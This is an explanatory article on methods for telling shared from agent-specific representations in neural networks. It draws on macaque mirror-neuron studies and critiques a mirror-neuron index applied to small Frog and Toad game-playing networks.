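# Telling shared from agent-specific representations in neural networks that process several agents

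## What it means for a unit to respond to a feature regardless of the agent

Many neural networks process more than one agent, such as the two players in a board game, a robot and its partner, or the speakers in a conversation. A network may encode a property of an agent, like being in distress or standing at a certain place, in the same way for all agents or differently for each. Neuroscientists have studied a version of this question since the early 1990s, when they found mirror neurons in macaques. These cells fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another act. Researchers can take the tests further in artificial networks because they can read and change every internal number.

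In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) trained small networks to choose moves in a game with two characters, Frog and Toad. Either character can run out of energy and get stuck, which Wyrick treats as distress. One of the networks had two internal layers of 17 artificial neurons, or units. The average output of one first-layer unit was about 0.005 when neither character was in distress, 0.04 when only Toad was, and slightly more when only Frog was. This unit may encode distress regardless of which character is suffering it, but a unit that detects a certain symbol in the input or favours a certain move could produce similar averages.

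### Units, activations and interventions

A unit receives a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation for that input. Wyrick's networks use the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

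Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, which in the Frog and Toad game consists of 100 numbers describing the ground, the characters, the flies overhead and the characters' energy, scores and positions. Each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer scores each of four possible moves. Training gradually changes the weights until the right moves get the highest scores. Nobody specifies what each unit should encode, so researchers have to find out after training.

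A single unit may respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares this to mixed selectivity, a similar phenomenon that neuroscientists have long studied in the brain. Researchers therefore study directions as well as single units. The activations of 17 units, for example, form a point in a 17-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed weighting of the units. A feature can lie along a direction even if no single unit represents it.

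To find such a direction, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the feature from the activations. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. The weights define the direction. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the feature, but, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out, the network may not use it.

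Questions of use call for an intervention. In an ablation, researchers silence chosen units, for example by setting their activations to zero, and look for what the network can no longer do. They can also ablate a direction:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Here h is the list of activations and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one. The formula removes the component of h along w and leaves the rest unchanged. The full title of *Refit the Probe* includes the warning that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. The feature may occupy more than one direction. On one of the paper's tasks, some early layers showed the full loss of accuracy only after several directions were removed.

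Patching replaces activations instead of deleting them. It overwrites some activations during a run with ones saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. If copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the answer to Paris, that activation was enough to produce the change. With two agents, one might copy a unit's activation from a run with Toad in distress into a run where neither agent is in distress, and check whether the network now chooses the move it would choose if Frog were in distress.

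Patching and ablation can give different results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that when two or more components carry the same information, patching any one of them can flip a decision while ablating any one of them changes nothing. A large effect is also uninformative by itself, since any disturbance of the same size might have done as much damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) proposes comparing the effect with that of equal-sized disturbances. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) includes a control of this sort, in which silencing units tuned to the distance between two agents harmed the network's estimates of that distance more than silencing an equal number of random units did.

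### Shared, agent-specific and role-relative codes

A representation is shared if the same unit or direction carries a feature in the same way whichever agent has it. Work on primates, such as *An Emerging Field of Primate Social Neurophysiology*, uses the term "agent-independent" for such signals. A representation is agent-specific if different units or directions carry the feature depending on which agent has it. A representation is role-relative if it depends on an agent's current role, such as player to move or speaker, and stays the same when another agent takes over that role.

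A role-relative code is easy to mistake for an agent-specific one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose the two speakers' emotions randomly and independently, and found the directions for each speaker's emotion separately on the human's turns and on the assistant's. On the human's turns alone, the directions for the human's emotions and for the assistant's were nearly at right angles, which looks agent-specific. But the direction for the assistant's emotion on the assistant's own turns closely matched the one for the human's emotion on the human's turns. The directions therefore distinguished the present speaker from the other speaker. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with generic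 characters.

Wyrick generated all game states from Frog's side, so Frog was always "self" and Toad always "other". If a unit in that network responds only to Frog's distress, the data do not show whether it is tied to Frog or to the self. Only a design in which the agents exchange roles can separate the two.

### The crossed design

To tell an effect of distress from an effect of Frog, an experimenter needs all four combinations: Frog calm, Frog in distress, Toad calm and Toad in distress. This is a crossed design. Suppose that the network receives one character at a time. A unit's activation then breaks down as follows:

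activation = baseline + effect of feature + effect of agent + interaction

or, in symbols,

activation = b + F·f + A·g + I·f·g

where f is +1 for a character in distress and −1 for a calm one, and g is +1 for Frog and −1 for Toad. The baseline b is the mean of the four activations. F is half the difference between the mean under distress and the mean without it, and A is half the difference between the mean for Frog and the mean for Toad. For the interaction I, one takes the rise that distress causes for Frog, subtracts the rise that it causes for Toad, and divides by four. Here are four invented units:

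| Unit | Frog calm | Frog in distress | Toad calm | Toad in distress | b | F | A | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress unit | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Frog-distress unit | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frog unit | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Offset distress unit | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The distress unit is shared because it has a feature effect and no interaction. The Frog-distress unit is agent-specific. Its interaction is as large as its feature effect, so distress raises its activation by 2(F + I) = 4 for Frog and by 2(F − I) = 0 for Toad. A researcher who checked only whether average activation rises with distress would mistake it for a general distress unit. The Frog unit has only an agent effect and marks identity. The offset distress unit starts from a higher level for Frog but rises by 4 for either character, so it encodes distress the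 same way for both and also carries some information about which character is which.

Real measurements vary from trial to trial, so researchers have to judge each effect against that noise. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, split neural activity into a part common to all conditions, parts for the stimulus, the decision and their interaction, and noise. They note that this is closely analogous to analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for crossed designs. Qi, Dal Monte and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, fitted the firing of each neuron in four areas of the macaque brain with two regressions, one with an interaction term and one without. The factors were what the monkey looked at (a face or an object) and how socially engaged it was. They classified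 neurons as pure if they followed a single factor, linear mixed if they added the two effects, and nonlinear mixed if the interaction term was needed to fit their firing. In these terms, the offset distress unit is linear mixed and the Frog-distress unit is nonlinear mixed. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* reports little sign of interactions between reward and location in prefrontal neurons. Most neurons that responded to both combined them linearly.

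The ReLU function can create an interaction on its own. Lowering the constant of the offset distress unit by 3 changes its sums to −1 and 3 for Frog and −3 and 1 for Toad. After the ReLU, the activations are 0, 3, 0 and 1, which gives F = 1, A = 0.5 and I = 0.5. The unit's output looks partly agent-specific, even though the effects of distress and agent on its sum are still additive.

If both characters are always present, as in Wyrick's game, "Frog calm" and "Toad calm" are the same situation, with nobody in distress, so A and I are necessarily equal. The usual solution is to vary each character's state separately and check whether the unit's response rises equally for Frog's distress and Toad's, as it does for a shared unit.

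### Sharing by units, subspaces and computations

The table above tests whether a single unit is shared. A subspace, which is a set of directions across many units, can also be shared, even if no unit passes the test. The unit from the ReLU example has activations 0, 3, 0 and 1, and a second unit that responds more strongly to Toad could have 0, 1, 0 and 3. Both units have an interaction. Their sum is 0, 4, 0 and 4, which matches the pattern of the distress unit, so a later layer that adds them receives the same distress signal for both characters. The sign of their difference shows which character is in distress.

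Researchers can test for this kind of sharing with cross-agent transfer, in which they train a probe for distress on Frog's cases and try it on Toad's. Qi and colleagues ran the equivalent test on their monkeys. They trained a decoder for social engagement on moments when the monkey looked at a face, and applied it to moments when it looked at an object. They did the same for gaze target across levels of engagement. Both transfers succeeded in the amygdala and the anterior cingulate gyrus, and both became worse when the researchers left out the linear mixed neurons. The drop makes sense because a neuron without an interaction changes by the same amount in both conditions. Transfer can also fail even when neurons respond to both agents' actions. Livi, Lanzilotto and colleagues (2019), in *Agent-based representations of objects and actions in the monkey pre-supplementary motor area*, found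 neurons that were active for both the monkey's and an experimenter's grasps, but these neurons did not support decoding of the grasped object across agents.

Finally, agents can share a computation, meaning that the same weights process each of them. Barez and colleagues describe how certain blocks of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, apply the same transformation at every position in the text, so a sentence about Frog and a sentence about Toad pass through the same weights. *Visual Para-Thinker++* (2026) describes a system in which the same weights are used for a main agent, several workers and a summariser, and special role markers in the input tell them apart. By contrast, each agent in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) has its own network and shares no weights with the others.

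Shared weights do not guarantee a shared representation. A unit with a weight of 4 on distress and a weight of −10 on a label for Toad never becomes active for Toad, although it runs the same calculation for both characters.

### Three false positives

In the Frog and Toad network, a unit can look like a shared distress unit without being one. The input represents a hopping Frog as 4 and a hopping Toad as 5, but either of them in distress as 9. A unit that only adds the two characters' numbers would get 9 when both are hopping, 14 when only Frog is in distress and 13 when only Toad is. It would respond to both kinds of distress, and slightly more to Frog's, as Wyrick's unit did. Wyrick chose the common symbol because he expected that uncertainty about who is who would lead the network to a shared code. But the common symbol also meant that some of the sharing was already in the input. If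 each character's distress had its own symbol, the network would have to learn what the two have in common.

A unit may also respond to something that often accompanies the feature. Characters in the game lose energy on rough ground, so a stuck character will often be standing on it, and a unit that detects rough ground under a character might be mistaken for a distress unit. Sofroniew and colleagues had this problem in a language model, where content unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced their emotion directions. To reduce this influence, they removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. They also changed only the dose in a sentence about taking a painkiller, so that only the meaning of the number could change the response. Another of their probes, meant to track a speaker's lasting emotional state, chose correctly among 15 emotions in 39% to 83% of test cases,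 depending on the scenario, compared with 7% by chance. But the passages from ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, and the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data.

Lastly, both cases may call for the same output. In Wyrick's network, the four first-layer units that responded to either character's distress all fed a second-layer unit whose only positive weight led to the move "leap", so these four units may encode that leaping is a good idea. This cannot be the full explanation, because three of the four also fed a unit for the move "help". Livi and colleagues had the same concern about their monkeys, so they recorded muscle activity to rule out hidden preparation of a movement. In a network, an experimenter can pick situations where Frog's distress and Toad's distress require different moves.

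### Identity cues

Whether a network can develop agent-specific codes at all depends on what tells it the agents apart. Such identity cues come in several kinds:

- a label, such as the 4 and 5 for Frog and Toad, a name in a text or a role marker;
- an input channel, if each agent's data always arrive at the same separate place in the input;
- order, if agents take turns and the network can work out whose turn it is from the sequence;
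- a separate training target, if the network must produce one output for its own position, say, and another for its partner's.

A cue to an agent's identity can survive indirectly. When only Frog is in distress, its label disappears, but Toad still appears as 5, so the 9 must be Frog. The labels help identify the agents unless both are in distress.

If nothing in the input identifies the agent, the inputs for Frog in distress and Toad in distress are identical. The network must then produce identical activations, and the interaction between agent and feature is zero whatever the network has learned. A shared code is evidence about what the network learned only if it could have represented the agents separately.

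## Monkey neurons active for one's own and for others' actions

Neurophysiologists discovered mirror neurons in 1992 in F5, a part of the macaque's premotor cortex, which prepares and guides movements. They had assumed that neurons there served only the animal's own actions. Gallese and colleagues named the cells in 1996 and defined them as neurons active both when the monkey acts and when it watches another act. They reported that more than 90% of these neurons responded to related actions in both cases. The finding encouraged the view that a monkey's brain uses the same code for another's actions as for the monkey's own.

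Pomper, Shams and colleagues (2023) point out in *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails* that the definition does not require a shared code. Gallese and colleagues noted only whether a neuron's firing rate changed from its resting level during an action, and did not compare how strongly the neuron fired for different actions.

### Why firing in both conditions is not enough

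Suppose that a neuron fires 4 times per second at rest and at these invented rates during two actions:

| | Lift | Twist |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey acts | 20 | 10 |
| Monkey watches | 6 | 16 |

All four rates exceed the resting level, so this is a mirror neuron. But it fires more for lifting than for twisting when the monkey acts, and more for twisting when the monkey watches. With the action as the feature in the crossed design, the feature effect F is 0 and the interaction I is 5. A decoder trained on the monkey's own actions would mistake every observed twist for a lift and vice versa.

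Pomper and colleagues recorded a neuron whose preferred action differed, for part of the time, between acting and watching. Just before the hand touched the object, the neuron fired most for a sideways shift when the monkey acted and most for a lift when the monkey watched. During the manipulation that followed, it fired most for the lift in both conditions.

The two monkeys sat at a rotating table with three objects. Each object allowed only one action: a lift, a twist or a shift to the right. A coloured light told the monkey which action to perform. In separate blocks of trials, the monkey watched a person on the other side of the table do the same task. The objects looked the same, so their appearance could not explain a difference in firing between the actions.

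Of 240 neurons in F5, 177 met the criterion for mirror neurons. The researchers divided the time from the start of the reach to the reward into 12 bins and examined every neuron in every bin, which gave 2,124 cases. Firing distinguished the three observed actions in 458 of them. In 184 of these, it did not distinguish the monkey's own actions at all, which rules out a shared code. The researchers applied three tests to the other 274:

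- The neuron fired at the same rate for each action in both conditions in 28 cases, no more than one would expect by chance.
- It had the same most or least preferred action in both conditions in 84 cases, more than expected by chance.
- A classifier trained on the monkey's own actions could identify the observed ones in 64 cases, also more than expected by chance.

According to the second and third tests, about a fifth of the mirror neurons had a shared code at some moment. Only two or three neurons, depending on the test, had a shared code whenever they distinguished observed actions.

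The researchers also trained classifiers on all 177 neurons together. A classifier trained on observed actions identified other observed actions perfectly when the object reached its target position. One trained on the monkey's own actions got at most 50% to 60% of the observed actions right, compared with 33% by chance. The population therefore had some code in common for the two agents, but it encoded most of its information about observed actions differently.

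The seating may explain part of the mismatch. When the person moved an object right, the monkey sitting opposite saw it move left. A neuron that encodes an object's direction of motion from the monkey's point of view would fail all three tests, even though it follows the same rule for both agents. Pomper and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation.

### Shared and exclusive subspaces

Jiang, Saggar, Ryu, Shenoy and Kao (2020) found in *Structure in neural activity during observed and executed movements* that the two kinds of movement share structure at the level of the neural population but not in single neurons. Their method divides the space of possible activity patterns into a shared subspace, where activity varies both when the monkey acts and when it watches, and two exclusive subspaces, where activity varies in only one of these conditions.

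A shared subspace in this sense is a weaker finding than a shared representation. The invented neuron above varies by 10 spikes per second in both conditions, so it would contribute to a shared subspace even though its preference reverses between them. Researchers therefore also need to test cross-agent transfer.

Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) used both approaches in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*. They recorded 433 premotor neurons in two macaques that grasped four objects, each with its own grip, and watched an experimenter do the same. Of these neurons, 285 were active in both conditions, and 240 of those had enough trials for analysis. For each neuron, they ranked the four grips by how strongly it fired and compared the rankings between conditions. They classed a neuron as congruent if its rankings were similar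 enough for long enough, and 67 of the 240 met this criterion.

The overlap between the subspaces was measured with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. The ten main directions during execution captured 65.4% of the variance in execution and 32.5% of the variance in observation. The ten main directions during observation captured 67.2% of the variance in observation and 26.7% of the variance in execution. The overlap was greater than chance but far from complete.

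Cross-agent transfer worked in both directions from the middle of the movement until the end of the hold. It depended entirely on the congruent neurons, since an equal number of incongruent neurons gave no significant transfer. Restricting the activity to the shared subspace improved transfer, but it still came mainly from the congruent neurons. The contrast between single neurons and populations is therefore less sharp than in the paper by Jiang and colleagues, because a minority of neurons with matching preferences carried most of the code that transferred.

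The incongruent neurons did support some transfer after canonical correlation analysis. This method finds one weighting of the activity during execution and another during observation, so that the two weighted sums rise and fall together across the grips. Because the weightings can differ, the method can align codes that no single decoder could read. It would align the invented neuron with itself by giving it a positive weight in one condition and a negative weight in the other. Researchers have also used it to align the activity of two different monkeys, which have no neurons in common. A high canonical correlation shows that the grips are related to each other in similar ways in both conditions, but not that the same direction carries them.

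In *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* (Zhao and Schieber, 2025), three monkeys turned, pushed or pulled four objects and watched an experimenter do the same, while electrode arrays recorded 37 to 100 mirror neurons per session. At each millisecond, the researchers averaged the neurons' activity for each of the four movements. This gave four points in a space with one dimension per neuron, which span a subspace of at most three dimensions. The researchers then measured the angles between the execution and observation subspaces, which range from 0°, where the subspaces share a direction, to 90°, where they are at right angles.

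In two monkeys, the angles between the execution and observation subspaces were only slightly smaller than those between randomly chosen subspaces, at every stage of the task. The third monkey showed some overlap, especially in one session. But canonical correlation analysis found a partial match between execution and observation, with a first correlation of 0.73 at the start of the final hold. This correlation was 0.88 between two random samples of execution trials from the same session, but only 0.65 between two samples of observation trials. Activity during observation varied so much that observation trials matched each other less well than they matched execution trials. Noise may therefore explain much of the gap between 0.73 and 0.88.

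Both studies found that the relations between movements are partly preserved, but they differ on how much the subspaces overlap. This may be partly because they measured different things. The principal components in Chatzimichail and colleagues' study include activity that rises and falls in the same way for every grip. Zhao and Schieber compared the four movements at single moments, which removes this common activity and leaves only what distinguishes the movements. They suggest that the common activity may represent the general class of action regardless of who performs it, while the rest represents the particular movement in an agent-dependent way. A neural network may likewise represent one feature in the same way for all agents and a more detailed one separately for each.

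This cannot be the whole explanation, because Chatzimichail and colleagues also found transfer for the particular grip. The two groups may have sampled different neurons. Zhao and Schieber suggest that their third monkey's electrodes happened to pick up more congruent neurons, and a larger share of such neurons would also make transfer more likely.

The answer also depends on the brain area. Jerjian, Sahani and Kraskov (2020), in *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex*, found similar representations of grasping during execution and observation in F5. In the primary motor cortex, many neurons were active during observation, but the population's activity was more like its activity when the monkey withheld a movement than when it made one. In two people with paralysis, Bougou and colleagues (2026) found shared representations of intended and observed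 hand actions in the superior parietal lobule, whereas the motor cortex responded only weakly to observed actions.

### A network fitted to the recordings

None of these recordings shows what would happen without a given kind of neuron. Mirror neurons are mixed in with other neurons, and researchers cannot yet switch off just one type in a monkey. Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues (2026), in *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model*, therefore built an artificial network in which they could switch off one type alone. They based it on recordings of 355 neurons by Ferroni, Albertini and colleagues (2021), in *Local and system mechanisms for action execution and observation*. The neurons came from the premotor areas F5 and F6 and from the anterior intraparietal area (AIP), which processes the visual features of objects and others' actions.

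In the recorded task, a sound signaled whether the monkey should grasp one of three objects (Go) or keep still (No-Go). The monkey also watched an experimenter follow the same instructions. Fully crossing the three objects, two instructions and two agents gives 12 conditions.

The model has one unit for each recorded neuron. It is a recurrent network, which means that the units feed back into one another and their activity unfolds over time. Each unit follows these equations:

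τᵢ · dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ + Iᵢ

rᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the unit's internal current, rᵢ is its firing rate on a scale from 0 to 1, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. The constant τᵢ sets how quickly the current changes. The external input Iᵢ contains signals for the object and the sound, a constant background current, and noise.

Training adjusted the weights and time constants until each unit's firing rate matched its recorded neuron's as closely as possible in all 12 conditions. The researchers used the shape of each neuron's electrical spikes to classify its unit as excitatory, which raises the activity of other units, or inhibitory, which lowers it. They allowed inhibitory connections only between units in the same area. They trained 20 networks from different random starting weights, and the simulated and recorded activity had an average correlation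 of 0.94.

The object and sound signals were the same whether the monkey acted or watched, so the researchers gave the network an identity cue by using separate input weights for execution and observation. These weights build some of the separation between agents into the model. Guglielmi and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the recurrent activity still differed between the two conditions when they removed the input and the noise.

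They then silenced units by holding their firing rates at zero while the network ran. They tested whether classifiers could still decode from the resulting activity whether the monkey was grasping or keeping still, whether the experimenter was grasping or keeping still, and which of the two was performing a grasp. All the classifiers were perfect before silencing.

| Units silenced | Monkey's own action | Experimenter's action | Identity of the agent |
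|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory | Much larger loss than for excitatory units in all areas | Much larger loss than for excitatory units in all areas | Strong loss in F5 and especially F6, little in AIP |
| Excitatory mirror | Smaller loss than for non-mirror units in F5 and F6 | Larger loss than for non-mirror units in AIP | No marked loss |
| Excitatory non-mirror | Larger loss than for mirror units in F5 and F6 | Smaller loss than for mirror units in AIP | No marked loss |

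Guglielmi and colleagues conclude that excitatory mirror neurons in AIP preferentially support the decoding of others' actions. The comparison in the table does not establish this, because it covers only observation. A preference would require the gap between mirror and non-mirror units to differ between observation and execution. The researchers tested for this interaction and found it in F5 and F6, but not in AIP (p = 0.38).

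The effect of the inhibitory units on decoding the agent's identity also has two possible explanations: these units may carry information about who is acting, or silencing them may disturb the rest of the network more. When the researchers left the network running normally and only hid up to 50 units from the classifier, its accuracy did not fall, so the remaining units still contained the information. Silencing must therefore have lowered accuracy by changing the activity of the rest of the network. Inhibitory units had more connections than excitatory ones, so silencing the same number of them probably caused a larger disturbance. The researchers compared equal numbers and equal percentages of units, but neither comparison makes the disturbances equal in size.

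They also trained a classifier to recognise the object when the monkey acted and tested it when the monkey watched, and vice versa. Accuracy was at chance in both directions. Livi and colleagues, by contrast, found that F6 neurons in monkeys carry a signal before a grasp that is shared between agents and indicates whether and how the object will be grasped. The model's classifier may have missed such a signal because it used only the 0.8 seconds after the sound ended, when the grasp took place. The separate input weights may also have contributed, since the signal for each object enters the network differently in the two conditions.

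A model of this kind can make predictions to test in animals, such as that blocking inhibitory neurons in F6 would blur the difference between one's own and others' actions. It cannot show that the brain is wired the same way, because many different sets of weights reproduce the same recordings. It also has no muscles or behaviour, so a drop in a classifier's accuracy does not show whether a monkey would act differently.

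The model also cannot explain why a shared or agent-specific code develops. It was trained to reproduce the recorded activity, so the units that respond to both agents do so because the monkeys' neurons did. Testing whether such units arise from learning a task requires a network that starts without them and is trained only on the task.

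## The Frog and Toad network: a search for mirror-like units in a small model

Wyrick's Frog and Toad networks start with random weights and learn only to choose moves in a game. A unit that responds to both characters' distress could therefore come from the task, the format of the input, or chance. The networks are so small that readers can check much of the analysis by hand from the published averages and weights.

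### The game and the training data

Frog and Toad travel through a world that shows 32 spaces at a time. Each player has four moves:

- hop: go one space forward and score a point, which requires at least one unit of energy but does not use it up;
- jump: try to catch a fly overhead, which restores up to four units of energy;
- leap: go five spaces forward at a cost of one unit of energy;
- help: give up one unit of energy so that the other player gains two and has a 25% chance of leaping forward.

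A player that runs out of energy on rough ground stays stuck until it catches a fly or the other player helps. The world scrolls only if both players keep moving, so a stuck player soon holds up the other.

The 100 numbers of the input have this layout:

| Position in the input | Content | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | Ground | 1 for solid, 2 for rough |
| 32–63 | Players | 0 for an empty space, 4 for Frog hopping, 5 for Toad hopping, 6 for jumping, 7 for leaping, 8 for helping, 9 for distress |
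| 64–95 | Flies | 1 for a fly, 0 for none |
| 96–99 | Energy, scores and positions | Standardised or set to zero during training |

Only the hopping symbols distinguish the two characters. If one is jumping and the other leaping, the symbols do not show which is which. If the energy numbers are zero, the 9 is the only direct sign of distress in the input.

Wyrick ran the game with random moves to collect about six million different states. He then wrote a function that labels each state with the approximately best move for Frog, and trained the networks to reproduce these labels. He left out Toad's moves because the two characters have the same abilities. The networks never play the game or earn points. They output "help" in the states that the function labels "help", so this output is not evidence of a motive to help.

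Wyrick tried 50 configurations, most with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 50 units. He saved a checkpoint of each network after every epoch (one pass through the training data), for a total of more than 3,500.

### The Mirror Neuron Score and the index built on it

Wyrick compared each unit's average activation in four scenarios: neither character in distress, only Frog, only Toad, and both. A unit's Mirror Neuron Score (MNS) is the smaller of two increases:

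MNS = min(only Frog − neither, only Toad − neither)

Each term stands for the unit's mean activation in that scenario. The score is positive only if the mean rises for both characters, and a strong response to one of them cannot make up for a weak response to the other. The Checkpoint Mirror Neuron Index (CMNI) is the average score of all N units in a checkpoint:

CMNI = (MNS₁ + MNS₂ + … + MNS_N) / N

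Neither formula uses the scenario in which both characters are in distress. Wyrick reports that checkpoints with an index above 0.005 and a validation loss (the network's error on states held back from training) below 0.06 consistently showed robust mirror patterns. Checkpoints with an index below 0.0005 showed little or no sign of them. The highest index among his examples is 0.0123.

### The first layer of one network

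Wyrick's main example, the network with two layers of 17 units, has an index of 0.0054 after 70 epochs. It chose the right move in 92% of 100,000 test states. It got all of the "jump" states right, 96% of the "help" states and 92% of the "hop" states, but only 57% of the "leap" states. The percentages for each move are based on reading the rows of the published table as the correct moves. Wyrick labels the rows as predictions, but their totals match the test set's intended mix of 40% hop, 40% jump, 10% leap and 10% help, so the row and column labels are probably swapped.

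The averages for the first layer give these scores:

| Unit | Neither | Only Frog | Only Toad | Both | Rise for Frog | Rise for Toad | MNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.101 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.129 | 0.052 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.109 | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 13 | 0.017 | 0.059 | 0.033 | 0.102 | 0.042 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
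| 11 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.066 | 0.005 |
| 9 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 0.011 | −0.008 | 0.054 | −0.008 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.029 | −0.004 | −0.011 | −0.011 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.004 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| 15 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.008 | −0.006 | −0.009 | −0.009 |
| Each of the other eight | about 0.042 | about 0.045 | about 0.037 | about 0.034 | about 0.003 | about −0.005 | about −0.005 |

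The scores add up to 0.036, an average of 0.0021 per unit. Wyrick identifies units 3, 7, 12 and 13 as candidate mirror neurons, and all four respond to both characters. But the rise for Frog is 1.2 times the rise for Toad in unit 3 and 2.8 times in unit 12. The score uses only the smaller rise, so it does not show how unequal the two rises are. By the standard of the crossed design, unit 3 is close to a shared distress unit, while units 12 and 13 are partly specific to Frog.

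The activations also vary a lot around their averages. When only Toad is in distress, unit 3's activation has a standard deviation of 0.037, about as large as its average rise. Its activation in a single state is therefore an unreliable sign of whether anyone is in distress.

Units 9 and 11 respond mainly to Toad, and may encode that Toad needs help and Frog is able to give it. Unit 9 averages 0.074 when only Toad is in distress and 0.011 when both are. A unit that encoded only Toad's distress would stay active in the second case, but a unit that also encoded Frog's ability to help would not, since a Frog without energy has none to share.

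They also show that the network could tell the characters apart, so shared units were not the only possible outcome.

### How a shared symbol can imitate a shared representation

A first-layer unit cannot detect the number 9 specifically, because it only multiplies each input by a weight. But 9 is the highest number in the part of the input that shows the players. A unit with the same positive weight on all 32 of these spaces and a suitable threshold would respond to a 9 in any of them, whoever it stood for.

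Recall the invented unit that only adds up the players' symbols. Suppose that it also subtracts 10, multiplies the result by 0.0125 and applies the ReLU:

activation = max(0, 0.0125 × (sum of symbols − 10))

Assume that characters who are not in distress are hopping. The unit then comes remarkably close to the published averages for unit 3:

| Scenario | Sum of symbols | Activation of the invented unit | Average activation of unit 3 |
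|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Only Frog | 9 + 5 = 14 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| Only Toad | 4 + 9 = 13 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Both | 9 + 9 = 18 | 0.100 | 0.101 |

The invented unit has no concept of distress, but by Wyrick's definition it would be a strong mirror candidate.

The match does not prove that unit 3 works this way. The invented unit would always have the same activation in a given scenario, whereas unit 3 varies a lot. The invented unit would also respond to a pair of characters who are leaping and helping, because their symbols add up to 15. If such pairs were common in the calm states, the invented unit's average there would be well above zero. Unit 3 probably also uses other parts of the input. But its four averages are not enough to tell a shared representation of distress from a simple sum of symbols.

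Wyrick emphasizes the scenario in which both characters are in distress and the symbols no longer show which one is Frog. There, activation rises 21-fold over the calm baseline in unit 3 and 47-fold in unit 7. Wyrick takes this as a sign that the network uses shared representations when identity is uncertain.

A unit that counts 9s above a threshold would behave the same way, because two 9s push it further above the threshold than one does. The multiples are large mostly because the baselines are low. Unit 13 rises only sixfold, but its absolute increase, 0.085, is close to unit 3's 0.096. The invented unit starts at zero, so its multiple would be infinite.

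The two explanations predict different activations when both characters are jumping. Both then appear as 6, so their symbols hide their identities even though neither is in distress. If uncertainty about identity drives unit 3, its activation should rise strongly here too, whereas the sum of symbols predicts only 0.025, a quarter of the value when both are in distress.

### What raises and lowers the index

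Even if the candidates were true mirror units, the index would be a poor way to compare networks, because it depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all of unit 3's input weights and its constant by 10, and dividing its output weights by 10, makes its activation ten times as large but leaves the signal to the next layer unchanged, so the network chooses the same move in every state. Yet the unit's score rises from 0.035 to 0.352. This alone would raise the network's index from 0.0054 to 0.0137, above the highest value among Wyrick's examples.

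Negative scores also cancel positive ones. In the first layer, five units have positive scores that total 0.108, and the other twelve have negative scores that total −0.072. A unit that becomes less active when a character is in distress therefore offsets part of a mirror unit's score without making the mirror unit any less mirror-like.

The eight nearly identical units in the last row of the first-layer table contribute about half of the negative total. Without them, the average for the layer would be 0.0081 instead of 0.0021. Even units with a score of zero would lower the index, because they increase N. A larger network can therefore get a lower index just because it has more units that play no part in responding to distress. This matters for Wyrick's claim that networks with too much capacity fail to develop shared representations.

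Wyrick also appears to have included the four output units, one for each move, in the index. Dividing each published example's total score by its index gives the number of units counted, which is 26 for a network with two hidden layers of 11 units and 19 for one with a single hidden layer of 15. Both counts are four more than the number of hidden units. If an output unit's activation rises when either character is in distress, this shows only that the same move became more attractive in both cases.

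For the main example, the calculation gives 38 units and a total score of about 0.204. The first layer, where Wyrick found his main evidence, accounts for only 0.036 of this. The averages he lists for three second-layer units add up to slightly less than zero, so most of the total must come from the other 14 second-layer units or from the outputs.

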